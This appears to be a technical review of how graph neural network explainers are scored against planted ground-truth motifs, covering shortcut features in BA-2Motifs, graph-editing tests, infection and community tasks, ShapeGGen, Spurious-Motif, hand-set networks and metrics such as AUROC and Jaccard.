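Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures on each dataset: the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), GraphConv (GC) and the Graph Echo State Network (GESN). GC uses separate weights for a node and for the sum of its neighbours. GESN applies the same layer repeatedly until the representations settle. Its message-passing weights are random, and only the final classifier is trained. The random weights are small enough that a signal shrinks with every step, so a node's representation depends mostly on what is close by. The best model of each architecture reached an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test graphs of all four datasets.

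They then applied Integrated Gradients (IG), class activation mapping (CAM), GNNExplainer and a random baseline to these networks, and compared the node scores with the motif. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked node scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. On HouseColors, IG and CAM scored at least 0.947 with every network. On the other three datasets, the scores for GESN were much lower, between 0.696 and 0.808. The researchers suspected that GESN used the mean degree, so they scored the same explanations against a second ground truth, which marks high-degree nodes because they pull the average towards class 1.

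| Dataset and explainer | GESN, motif | GESN, degree | GIN, motif | GIN, degree | GC, motif | GC, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, IG | 0.776 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| BA-2Motifs, CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid, IG | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA2grid, CAM | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse, IG | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.823 | 1.0 |
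| GridHouse, CAM | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN used node degree to solve the three tasks, while GIN and GC relied more on the motif. The contrast is sharpest on BA-2Motifs with IG, where GIN scores 1.0 against the motif and 0.412 against the degree rule, while GESN scores 0.776 and 1.0, respectively.

A score of 0.776 is about what ranking nodes by degree alone would get, so it need not mean that the motif was partly detected. Most nodes in the base tree have one neighbour, while every motif node has at least two. On graphs built by the same procedure, ranking nodes by their number of neighbours puts a house node above a base node about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. An explainer could therefore score well above chance on a network that does not use the motif at all.

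### Can explainers reveal what the model learned?

The researchers use the explainers' output to infer what the networks learned, which is circular if the aim is to find out whether the explainers work. They set GNNExplainer aside as unreliable because most of its scores were closer to the random baseline's than to those of IG and CAM. But in GESN's case, they treat a poor match with the motif as evidence about the network.

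The two explainers they kept, IG and CAM, often give conflicting results for the same trained network. GIN and GC were each tested on the three datasets that contain the shortcut. In four of these six combinations, IG fits the degree rule better and CAM fits the motif better. On BA-2Motifs, both explainers fit the motif better for GIN and the degree rule better for GC. The GC result, 0.958 to 0.893 for one explainer and 0.965 to 0.843 for the other, contradicts the claim that GC relies more on the motif. The claim about GIN and GC therefore depends mainly on trusting CAM over IG on the other two datasets.

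We have some reason to trust CAM more than IG. In these networks, the score for a class is a sum over nodes, apart from any constant, and CAM reports each node's term. IG measures how the output responds to a node's input feature, which here is the same meaningless value for every node. When the network sums messages, that feature enters the computation once at the node itself and once at each neighbour, so nodes with many neighbours tend to score high whatever the network has learned. Fontanesi and colleagues give much the same reason for IG's high scores against the degree rule. But CAM can show only that a house node contributed to the prediction, not which edges or neighbour counts made it do so, because a node's final representation already contains information from its neighbours.

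The second ground truth is also a weak test of the degree rule because it rewards any score that rises with degree, including one that does so for the reason just given. A perfect ranking by degree gets 1.0 whatever threshold separates high from low. This may be why GESN was unaffected by the difference between the paper's threshold, "greater than 3", and the threshold of 3 or more in the same researchers' follow-up. The marking also does not faithfully explain a network that uses the mean degree, since every edge in a 25-node graph raises the mean by the same 0.08. In a cycle graph, the marked nodes even push towards "house", against the network's prediction.

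The evidence that GESN uses the motif is still fairly strong. Two explainers agree on this across three datasets, GESN's design favours local information, and the scores against the motif rise to 0.963 and 0.994 on HouseColors, where the mean degree is useless. The rise on HouseColors is harder to interpret than it seems, because the colours also give the network new information.

The follow-up, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, varied the number of layers and used only CAM. It also added a fourth architecture, Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), which scales its messages by a function of the node's degree and so has direct access to it. The researchers kept every configuration whose average validation accuracy was above 90%. These are the average scores on BA-2Motifs:

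| Network and ground truth | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GIN, degree | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GC, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GC, degree | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PNA, motif | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PNA, degree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

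The first column is a check on CAM. A one-layer network on these graphs can only use neighbour counts, so its explanation should follow degree, and it does. Deeper networks have no known answer to compare with, but the gradual change from degree to motif is expected as each node receives information from further away. The table may also explain why GC was an exception in the first study. Its CAM scores there, 0.843 and 0.965, are close to the averages for two layers, so the GC network in that study may have been shallow.

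Explanations differed even among two-layer GINs trained on BA-2Motifs. Networks with small weights gave explanations closer to the degree rule, and those with large weights gave explanations closer to the motif. If CAM's result is correct, two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can need different ground truths. A researcher then has to check the particular network whose explanations are being scored, rather than rely on a result for its architecture.

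Using a self-explainable network does not necessarily avoid the circularity. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) shows that many such networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

### A model that accepts the wrong shapes

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) tests a network more directly. It generates a graph from scratch that the network scores as highly as possible for a chosen class, rather than explaining single predictions. It also keeps the network's representation of that graph close to the class average in the training data. The generated graph shows what the network responds to most strongly, and a researcher can compare it with the motif.

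One of Wang and Shen's datasets has five classes of graphs, with nodes in five colours. Four classes each have their own motif, and the fifth, "Others", has none. One motif is House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn in its square. The network they trained on this dataset had a test accuracy of 0.9964. But the graph that GNNInterpreter generated for House-X was not a House-X, although the network assigned it to that class with a probability of 1. From this graph, they guessed that the network relied on how many neighbours the nodes of each colour had, and on those neighbours' colours.

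They then took the real House-X and drew up eight wrong motifs that also satisfy the guessed rule. For each of 5,000 base graphs, they attached each of the nine motifs in turn to the same node. The network classified the real motif as House-X in 4,990 cases. It also classified each wrong motif as House-X in between 2,749 and 4,403 cases, or about 66% of the time overall. It classified the rest as "Others", and none as any of the other three motif classes.

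GNNInterpreter only supplied candidate shapes to test. The evidence that the network accepts them comes from its own predictions, so it would stand even if GNNInterpreter were unreliable. The high score for the real motif also shows that the base graphs alone did not disrupt the network's predictions.

Each wrong motif was identical across all 5,000 graphs and was attached at the same node of a given base, yet the network accepted it on some bases and rejected it on others. The base must therefore have influenced the outcome, so the guessed rule can't be the network's whole rule. A mask over the House-X motif would cover too much, because other arrangements of edges also work, and it would leave out the base.

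### Testing the model without an explainer

The same kind of test works on the standard benchmarks because the ground-truth mask shows which edges belong to the motif. A researcher can edit the motif and the base separately, even in a dataset that someone else generated, and compare the trained network's predictions on the original and edited graphs. Four kinds of edit are useful.

1. Swap the motif. Keep the base and the point of attachment, and replace the house with a cycle or the cycle with a house. If the prediction stays the same, the network doesn't use the difference between the motifs.
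2. Break one motif edge at a time. This shows whether the network needs the whole shape or only part of it, such as the roof. Breaking an edge in the base instead shows whether the motif's edges matter more than others.
3. Vary the base. Attach the same motif to new base graphs, including larger ones. If the network relies on the motif alone, its predictions should not change.
4. Separate the motif from the shortcut. Change a property that might serve as a shortcut while leaving the motif alone, or change the motif while holding that property constant.

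The fourth edit is needed because the first can mislead. In BA-2Motifs, turning a house into a cycle means removing its crossing edge, which also lowers the mean degree from 2.08 to 2.00. A network that detects houses and one that computes the mean degree will both change their prediction. The table below lists the predictions of three rules for several edited graphs. The first rule predicts "house" if the graph contains a house and "cycle" otherwise. The second predicts "house" if the mean degree is above 2.04, and the third if there are more than 25 edges.

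| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | House present? | Mean degree | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle graph, unedited | 25 | 25 | 2.00 | cycle | cycle | cycle |
| House graph, unedited | 25 | 26 | 2.08 | house | house | house |
| House replaced by a cycle | 25 | 25 | 2.00 | cycle | cycle | cycle |
| Cycle graph, one base leaf moved | 25 | 25 | 2.00 | cycle | cycle | cycle |
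| Cycle graph, one edge added to the base | 25 | 26 | 2.08 | cycle | house | house |
| Cycle graph, one leaf added to the base | 26 | 26 | 2.00 | cycle | cycle | house |
| House graph with a base of 60 nodes | 65 | 66 | 2.03 | house | cycle | house |
| House without its floor edge, one edge added to the base | 25 | 26 | 2.08 | cycle | house | house |

The mean degree and the number of edges are interchangeable as long as every graph has 25 nodes, but adding a single leaf (a node with one neighbour) distinguishes them. On the larger base, the house hardly affects the mean degree, so a network with a mean-degree threshold of 2.04 would no longer classify the graph as a house.

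The cycle graph built edge by edge earlier illustrates the fifth row. Suppose nodes 14 and 19 of its base tree are leaves. Adding an edge between them brings the graph to 26 edges and the mean degree to 2.08. The five-node cycle does not change, and the graph still contains no house, because a house needs two cycles that share an edge. In the mean-degree network described above, the sum goes from $-1$ to $+1$ and the prediction changes to "house", whereas a network that recognises houses still predicts "cycle".

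Joining two leaves also keeps the number of nodes with three neighbours the same, because each leaf goes from one neighbour to two. If the prediction flips, the network can't simply have been counting those nodes.

How much the scores change matters, as well as whether the prediction flips. Suppose the difference between the "house" and "cycle" scores rises by 4 when the researcher turns the cycle into a house, and by 1 when the researcher adds an edge to the base instead. Even if the prediction stays at "cycle" in the second case, the network is somewhat sensitive to the extra edge. The two increases would be equal if the network used only the mean degree, and the second would be zero if it used only the motif. Averaging over many graphs and many pairs of leaves keeps the result from depending on one unusual base.

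Neither of the 2024 papers by Fontanesi and colleagues reports such a test, though it would settle much of what their explainers leave open. If Fontanesi and colleagues are right, adding one edge to the base should flip nearly all of GESN's "cycle" predictions and few of a five-layer GIN's. The two-layer GINs should fall in between, and predictions should flip more often in those with small weights.

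The test also helps when someone has deliberately put a shortcut into the data. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset for training a biased network and checking whether explainers expose the bias. The paper tunes each explainer on a network trained on the unbiased version, where the parameter $\gamma$ is 0, and then applies it to a network trained at $\gamma = 0.7$. It notes that the correct explanations for the biased network are unknown. Whoever made the data knows which shortcut is available, but only a test of the trained network can show how much the network relies on it. Faber and colleagues also proposed replacement benchmarks, which are meant to leave the network fewer alternative patterns it could use.

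### What edited graphs cannot show

If BA-2Motifs follows its recipe, every base graph in the training data is a tree. Adding an edge to the base creates a cycle outside the motif, which never occurs in either class of the training data. A flip to "house" could therefore be a response to the extra cycle rather than to the mean degree. Adding edges between nodes at different distances produces extra cycles of different lengths. If only the short cycles cause flips, the mean degree is probably not the reason. Moving a leaf elsewhere in the tree is a useful comparison because the base remains a tree with the same number of nodes and edges. If that also flips many predictions, the network is sensitive to the base in some way that has little to do with the shortcut under test.

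The larger base avoids the extra cycle, but its unfamiliar size can cause other problems in a network that sums over all nodes. A house without its floor edge isn't a motif of either class, so there is no correct label to compare the prediction with. The same difficulty affects any explanation score that depends on deleting parts of a graph.

On the training graphs, the motif and the mean degree always agree, so the labels don't favor either one. Editing a graph so that the two disagree shows which one the network follows. The edit is less informative about how much each contributed on the original graphs, where the network may have combined them. For estimating these contributions, small edits that change the score smoothly are better evidence than large ones that only flip the label.

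A network that still predicts "cycle" after the extra edge is added has passed a test for only one shortcut. It may recognise a house by the roof alone, or by two adjacent nodes that have three neighbours each and share a neighbour with two. Removing the floor edge of the house, and adding an edge to the base graph to keep the mean degree at 2.08, tests whether the roof is enough. If the network still predicts "house", it probably doesn't need the floor edge, and the six-edge mask marks at least one edge too many.

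## Designing tasks in which the model's evidence is known

Editing graphs can show that a trained network ignores part of the motif, but by then the benchmark is unsuitable for scoring explanations of that network. Several researchers have tried to design tasks that a network can solve accurately only by using the marked evidence. Another approach is to set the strength of a shortcut and check whether the network follows it. A third is to choose the network's weights by hand, so that nobody has to infer what it uses.

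### Infection along a path

Faber and colleagues propose three tasks: infection, community detection and negative evidence. In the infection task, a random directed graph contains a few infected nodes, and the network predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected node, measured along the direction of the edges. The correct explanation is the path the infection would take to reach the node.

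Longa and colleagues use a variant with three labels. Their graph has 1,000 nodes, and each possible edge exists with a probability of 0.004, so a node has about four incoming edges. Fifty randomly chosen nodes are infected, and each node's features show only whether it is infected.

| Label | Distance from the nearest infected node | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the node itself |
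| 1 | 1 or 2 | any path of one or two edges from an infected node |
| 2 | 3 or more | all paths of up to two edges that lead to the node |

Label 2 depends on there being no infection nearby. Its mask covers about 15 edges on average, because the network has to check every node that could reach the target in two steps.

Since the infections are random, little else in the graph predicts the label. A node with many incoming edges is more likely to be near an infected node, but a network that used only this cue would make many mistakes. Deleting an edge or healing a node produces a graph much like the training graphs, with a label that follows from the rule. High test accuracy is therefore evidence that the network is accurate on edited graphs too, unlike in BA-2Motifs.

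By a rough calculation, about 45% of the nodes with label 1 have more than one valid path. Any one of these paths is enough for the label, so the rule doesn't determine which one the network uses. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by explaining only nodes with a single shortest path. Its version of the task has a separate class for each distance from 0 to 4 and a sixth for anything further. The paper leaves out the sixth class because it has no ground-truth explanation.

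Deleting any edge of a unique shortest path increases the distance and changes the label, so every marked edge is necessary. But if the distance is two or more, the path is not sufficient, because infecting a closer node would also change the label. In Longa and colleagues' variant, a path of one or two edges is sufficient for label 1 regardless of the rest of the graph, but may not be necessary.

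Explainers that search for whole paths do well on this task. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* scores walks through the network, and its five highest-ranked walks include the true path with a recall of 94.22%. Two simpler methods, which build walks from the edges Integrated Gradients scores highest, do clearly worse. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* uses an exact search for the highest-scoring path and reports better results than with an approximate search of this kind. In its example, the exact search traces all three steps back to the infected node.

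*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* says only that well-trained networks "are expected to use" the path. That expectation is more plausible here than for the house, but the network's design still matters when several infected nodes are nearby. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) used an earlier infection task, in which a sick person infects contacts unless the contact is virtual or the other person is immune. The network predicts everyone's state after one step.

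In the paper's example, node 1 infects node 2, and the three explainers assign importance differently. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient, gives high importance to node 2. Guided backpropagation, which uses a modified gradient, identifies node 1 as the source but gives the edge very little importance. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output back through the network, gives importance to both node 1 and the non-virtual edge. It ignores node 4 because the network takes the maximum over its inputs. If two sick neighbours can infect a node, a network that sums over its inputs would respond to both, but one that takes the maximum may respond to only one, so the two networks need different masks for the same graph.

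A related test uses networks that imitate an algorithm. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), a network learns to run breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a source. For each node the search reaches, an explainer picks the neighbour that most influenced the prediction, and the correct answer is the node from which the search arrived. The explainer picks the right neighbour in 93.85% of cases, and 82.16% of full paths back to the source contain no error. The paper notes that an error could come from the network or from the explainer.

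### Communities and opposing evidence

In a community task, the network has to identify the densely connected group that a node belongs to, and the evidence is spread over many edges. Suppose most nodes have a colour that shows their community, and an uncoloured node has edges to six red nodes and two blue ones. "Red" remains the best answer after deleting any one of these edges, so no single edge is necessary. A correct explanation should rank the six edges to red nodes above the two to blue nodes, but there is no obvious cutoff for how many edges it should include. Faber and colleagues' code uses four-layer networks for their community experiment, so evidence from up to four steps away can also affect the prediction.

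Evidence can also count against a prediction. In one of the tasks in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, the network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The network has a single linear layer that sums the messages, and no bias terms. Ignoring uncoloured neighbours and the node's own features, its score for "red" over "blue" is

$$s = \alpha R - \beta B,$$

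where $R$ and $B$ are the numbers of red and blue neighbours. Perfect accuracy leaves little freedom in the weights. If the data include a node with ten red and nine blue neighbours and another with the numbers reversed, then $10\alpha > 9\beta$ and $9\alpha < 10\beta$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ must therefore be between 0.9 and about 1.11. An accurate network of this form has to count edges of both colours and weight them almost equally.

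Here the network's design makes the model's rule match the labelling rule, because a single linear layer can't represent most other rules. The paper reports perfect accuracy and finds that the gradient with respect to each edge recovers the correct explanation. This is an easy case for gradients, since in a linear network the gradient for an edge is what that edge adds to the score.

Other explainers can fail even here. If a node has five blue neighbours and three red ones, the red edges count against "blue", so a correct explanation gives them negative scores, which GNNExplainer's mask does not allow. Dropping the red edges makes "blue" more certain and reduces the penalty on the mask's size, and both effects favour treating those edges as irrelevant.

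Faber and colleagues' negative-evidence experiment, which is named "saturation" in their code, also uses a one-layer network. A saturated output barely changes with further evidence because it is already close to certain. Suppose a node has 12 more blue neighbours than red ones, and each blue neighbour adds 1 to the score for "blue". Removing one blue neighbour lowers the probability of "blue" from about 0.999994 to 0.999983. An explainer that uses changes in probability will measure almost no effect from any single edge, although every blue edge contributes equally to the score.

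### ShapeGGen

ShapeGGen, the generator introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, tries to avoid the known faults of planted-motif benchmarks without restricting the network in this way. It grows many small subgraphs around copies of a motif $S_i$, with node set $\mathcal{V}_{S_i}$, and connects them into one large graph. The label of a node $v$ is the number of motifs that include at least one of its neighbours, minus one:

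$$y(v) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{V}_{S_i} \cap \mathcal{N}_v \neq \varnothing\big] - 1.$$

The generator discards any connecting edge that would put more than $K$ motifs next to a node, so the labels run from 0 to $K-1$. These are the settings for the standard dataset, SG-Base:

| Parameter | Meaning | SG-Base |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | motif | house |
| $N_s$ | number of initial subgraphs, each with one motif | 1,200 |
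| $n_s$ | expected number of nodes per subgraph | 11 |
| $p$ | probability of connecting two subgraphs | 0.006 |
| $K$ | number of classes | 2 |
| $n_f$, $n_i$ | node features, and how many are informative | 11, 4 |
| $s_f$ | how far apart the classes are in the informative features | 0.6 |
| $c_f$ | clusters per class in the informative features | 2 |
| $\phi$ | noise in the protected feature, a stand-in for gender or race | 0.5 |
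| $\eta$ | whether similar nodes tend to be connected (positive) or not (negative) | 1 |
| $L$ | number of network layers assumed for the mask | 3 |

The paper claims that its ground-truth explanations are unique and free of redundant evidence, weak predictors and trivial answers. The masks don't support the claim of uniqueness, because the label depends on which motifs touch a node's immediate neighbours, but the mask marks every motif node within $L$ hops, where $L$ is three in SG-Base.

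Suppose node $v$ has a single neighbour, which belongs to house A, and this neighbour also has an edge to the top of house B. Only house A touches $v$'s neighbourhood, so the label is 0. The three-hop mask marks all five nodes of house A and three nodes of house B, even though removing house B would not change the label.

A house is at most two steps across, so any house that touches a neighbour of $v$ lies within three hops of $v$. A network may therefore need to look three hops away to recognise the house or to tell one house from two. But a mask that followed the labelling rule would mark only the houses that touch a neighbour of $v$.

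The edge mask has further problems. It marks every edge between two marked nodes, including the edge joining house A to house B, which belongs to neither house. The paper's formula also marks the edge between $v$ and house A, but its algorithm doesn't. That edge matters to the label, since without it $v$ would not be next to a house.

A model can also predict the label from the node features, because the generator computes the labels first and then draws the four informative features from distributions that depend on them. Suppose the two classes are equally large and one such feature has a mean of 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero then classifies about 73% of nodes correctly without using any edges. Averaging the feature over a node and four neighbours with the same label raises this to about 91%.

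The remaining features may also reveal something about the label, although the feature mask marks them as irrelevant. The generator adjusts these features to make connected nodes more or less similar, and it chooses pairs of nodes according to whether their labels match.

A second way to predict the label matters only if the network uses it. The paper tests each explanation of the features by keeping the highest-scoring quarter of them and measuring how much the predicted probabilities change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even random feature masks change them by only 0.016, compared with 0.579 for random node masks. This suggests that the networks relied very little on the features, at least on those of the node being classified. If so, the structural ground truth is more trustworthy, but it makes little sense to score explainers by whether they find the four informative features.

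The paper's result tables give no accuracies for the trained networks, so the claim about weak predictors is hard to check. Two thirds of SG-Base nodes are in class 1, so a network that ignored the graph could reach 67% accuracy. The paper tests for trivial answers only by comparing the explainers with random masks, not with a baseline such as personalized PageRank. The 1,200 houses would account for about 46% of the dataset's nodes, so a mask covering a node's whole receptive field would often be nearly half right.

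Another ShapeGGen dataset, SG-Unfair, sets $\phi$ to 0.75, so the protected feature disagrees with the label for about three quarters of the nodes. A network could use this feature by predicting the label opposite to its value. The paper finds that most explanations hardly change when the protected feature changes, and concludes that the explainers fail to capture the unfairness. But the networks may not have used the feature, in which case the explanations should not have changed.

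### When the base predicts the label

Spurious-Motif, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a shortcut on purpose. Each of three classes has its own motif, and each graph also has a base from one of three families. The motif alone determines the label, but each family is paired with one class, and a bias $b$ sets how often they occur together:

$$P(\text{base family } j \mid \text{motif } i) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } j = i,\\[2pt] (1-b)/2 & \text{if } j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

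Di Mauro and colleagues use $b = 1/3$, so the base carries no information about the label. At $b = 0.9$, a network that recognises only the base is right on 90% of graphs from the same distribution, but on only a third of graphs with $b = 1/3$.

A faithful explanation of such a network should highlight the base. If it gives every base edge a higher score than every motif edge, its AUROC against the motif is 0, the worst possible. An explainer that highlights the motif would get a perfect AUROC even though its explanation is wrong.

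The dataset makes this mismatch easy to detect. At $b = 0.9$, one graph in ten combines a motif with a base from another class's family. On these graphs, the network is using the motif if it predicts the motif's class, and the base if it predicts the base's class. Unlike the edited BA-2Motifs graphs, these graphs occur in the training data, so unfamiliar structure does not explain the result.

Even if we know that the network relies on the base, we don't have a complete ground-truth mask. The network may recognise a base family from a few nodes or from its average number of neighbours, in which case a mask of the whole base would include too much. It may also use both the base and the motif, with the motif determining the prediction only when they conflict. Setting $b$ to 1/3 removes the correlation with the base family, but the network can still identify a motif by counting its edges or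 by finding only part of it.

### Two houses and the path between them

Di Mauro and colleagues introduce a task called Synth-Dist, in which they plant two house motifs in a Barabási–Albert graph at a chosen distance from each other. The label depends on whether that distance is below or above a threshold. Every graph contains two houses, so finding a house is not enough to predict the label. The ground-truth mask marks both houses and the shortest path between them.

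The researchers trained the Graph Isomorphism Network on this task with ten random seeds at each depth. The average test accuracy was 0.62 with two layers and 1.00 with five. This supports the idea that the network needs information from distant parts of the graph, because the two-layer networks should have done much better if a purely local cue had been enough.

If the classes are about equally large, an accuracy of 0.62 still suggests a weak local cue. The cue may be the position of the houses. Nodes that are far apart in a Barabási–Albert graph tend to be far from the hubs, so the surroundings of one house may give some information about its distance to the other. Comparing graphs whose houses have similar surroundings but are different distances apart would test this.

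The path also has a different role in each class. If the houses are close together and only one short path joins them, deleting an edge on that path increases the distance and can change the label to "far", so the path is necessary. If the houses are already far apart, deleting an edge on the path leaves them far apart. Their label depends on there being no short path anywhere, which a mask over one long path cannot show. The mask therefore suits the "near" graphs better, although even there the network may identify each house by only some of its edges.

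### Models with weights set by hand

In all these tasks, training still determines what the network uses. Setting the weights by hand removes that uncertainty. None of the tests described so far does this, though the linear network for red and blue neighbours comes close.

The edge counter described earlier is a simple example. With the feature 1 at every node and a plain sum over neighbours, half the total over the graph is the number of edges, $|E|$. The network outputs

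$$f(G) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v k_v - 25.5 = |E| - 25.5$$

and predicts "house" if the output is positive. On BA-2Motifs graphs that follow the recipe, the output is 0.5 for a house graph and −0.5 for a cycle graph, so the accuracy is perfect.

We can find each edge's contribution by multiplying its messages by a weight $g_e$ between 0 and 1. The output becomes $\sum_e g_e - 25.5$, which has a derivative of 1 with respect to every edge weight. Deleting any edge lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients, starting from a graph with no edges, also gives every edge a score of 1. For a house graph, the scores add up to 26, the difference between its output of 0.5 and the empty graph's output of −25.5.

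The faithful edge explanation therefore gives every edge the same score. A house graph has 6 motif edges and 20 other edges, so there are 120 pairs of one motif edge and one other edge. Every pair is tied, and counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of $60/120 = 0.5$.

The faithful node explanation, however, ranks nodes by degree, because each node contributes half its number of neighbours to the output. As calculated earlier, this ranking scores about 0.78 against a house, even though the network cannot detect houses.

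The example also shows which explainers might find a house even though the network does not detect one. GNNExplainer optimises a mask whose effect on this network depends only on the sum of its values, so the prediction gives no reason to rank one edge above another. Any ranking comes from the mask's random starting values and should score about 0.5 on average. PGExplainer uses the representations of each edge's end nodes, which here contain their neighbour counts, so it could systematically rank edges higher when both ends have several neighbours. Many of these edges are in the motif, so PGExplainer could score highly, but this would be an error because the network treats all edges alike.

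SubgraphX has a different bias, towards nodes with many neighbours. In this network, its Shapley value for a set of nodes is half the sum of their neighbour counts. A house with one joining edge gets 6.5, while a base node with six neighbours, grouped with four of them that have two neighbours each, gets 7. Whether SubgraphX returns the house or a group around a hub therefore depends on the base graph, even though the network treats all edges alike.

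A second hand-set network can provide the opposite answer on the same graphs. Give each node a second feature $m_v$, which is 1 in the motif and 0 elsewhere, and compute

$$h_v = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v} m_u - 2(1-m_v)\Big), \qquad f(G) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v h_v - 5.5.$$

$h_v$ is the number of neighbours in the motif for a motif node, and 0 for every base node. It is 0 for base nodes because they have at most one motif neighbour and the formula subtracts 2. Half the sum of $h_v$ is therefore the number of motif edges, which is 6 for a house and 5 for a cycle. This network also classifies every graph correctly, but only the motif edges contribute, so the faithful edge explanation has an AUROC of 1.

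Running an explainer on both networks shows whether it responds to the model or is biased toward certain shapes. If it scores 0.95 on the second network and 0.5 on the first, it is responding to the model. If it scores 0.95 on both, it would find the house whatever the model used. A benchmark with only one trained network cannot distinguish the two.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

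A failure on a hand-set network is easier to interpret than a success. If an explainer scores the house motif higher than the rest of the graph when every edge contributes equally, the explanation is wrong, and the network's training can't be the cause. This doesn't prove that the explainer fails on most trained networks. Di Mauro and colleagues make a similar point about their networks with random weights, which show that two ways of deleting an edge can give different outputs, but not that they always will.

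Success on the hand-set networks carries over less well to trained networks because the hand-set ones are simple. In both examples, each edge adds a fixed amount to the output whatever the other edges do. A trained network may use two edges only in combination, treat several parts of a motif as interchangeable, or produce an output that stops changing once enough evidence is present. An explainer can handle the additive examples perfectly and still fail in these cases. Hand-set networks could include such behaviour, but their designer would have to choose which kinds to build in.

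Fontanesi and colleagues argue that equally accurate networks can follow different rules, which also makes it hard to know which hand-set network resembles a trained one. In a review of tests of image explainers, Chaszczewicz warns that the method, model and task interact, and that results on data with known ground truth may not apply to a real dataset.

The hand-set result matches trained networks in one case. The edge counter's faithful node explanation scores about the same against the motif as the explanations of Fontanesi and colleagues' one-layer networks on BA-2Motifs. Explanations of their deeper Graph Isomorphism Networks scored much higher, so the edge counter is not a good guide to what those networks use.

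## Scoring an explanation against the motif

We can learn about an explainer from its score against the motif only when we know what the network uses. Even then, the same explanation can get very different scores depending on the formula and on choices that often appear only in a footnote or in the code.

### One ranking, several scores

Suppose an explainer ranks the 26 edges of a BA-2Motifs house graph by importance, and the six motif edges land at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Let $M$ be the set of motif edges, $B$ the set of the 20 other edges, and $S_k$ the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Three common measures compare $S_k$ with $M$:

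$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|S_k \cap M|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{|S_k \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard at } k = \frac{|S_k \cap M|}{|S_k \cup M|}.$$

Precision falls when the selection includes edges outside the motif, and recall falls when it misses motif edges. The Jaccard index falls in both cases.

| $k$ | Motif edges in the top $k$ | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Jaccard of a perfect ranking |
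|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/7 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 5/7 | 5/6 | 5/8 | 6/7 |
| 10 | 6 | 6/10 | 1 | 6/10 | 6/10 |

AUROC needs no cutoff. If $s_e$ is the score of edge $e$, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|B|}\sum_{e \in M}\sum_{f \in B}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_e > s_f] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_e = s_f]\Big).$$

The example has $6 \times 20 = 120$ pairs. The motif edges at ranks 4, 5 and 6 each come after one background edge (the one at rank 3), and the motif edge at rank 10 comes after four. So seven pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 113/120, or 0.94.

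*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) uses Jaccard with $k$, the size of the selected set, equal to the size of the motif. This avoids having to choose a threshold, and the score reaches 1 only if the selected set is exactly the motif. But it requires knowing the size of the correct explanation, which is unknown for a real graph. Because the two sets are the same size, precision $P$ and recall are equal, and Jaccard becomes $P/(2-P)$. On a single graph, Jaccard therefore ranks explanations in the same order as precision, and the only difference is that it penalises errors more heavily.

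AUROC and Jaccard can rank explainers differently. Suppose a graph has six motif edges and 20 others. An explainer that ranks five motif edges first and the sixth last has a Jaccard of 5/7 at $k=6$ and an AUROC of 100/120, or 0.83. An explainer that puts the motif edges at ranks 3 to 8 has a lower Jaccard (4/8) but a higher AUROC (0.90). Groß and colleagues report a similar reversal on BA-2Motifs, where they score nodes instead of edges. GNNExplainer is slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients on Jaccard (0.57 to 0.54) but behind on AUROC (0.82 to 0.89). The Jaccard difference means little, though, because the standard deviations over five seeds are 0.14 and 0.12.

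AUROC also rises with the number of background edges. If the same ten edges rank highest in a graph of 100 edges, seven pairs are still in the wrong order, but now out of 564, so AUROC rises to 0.99 while Jaccard at 6 stays at 5/7.

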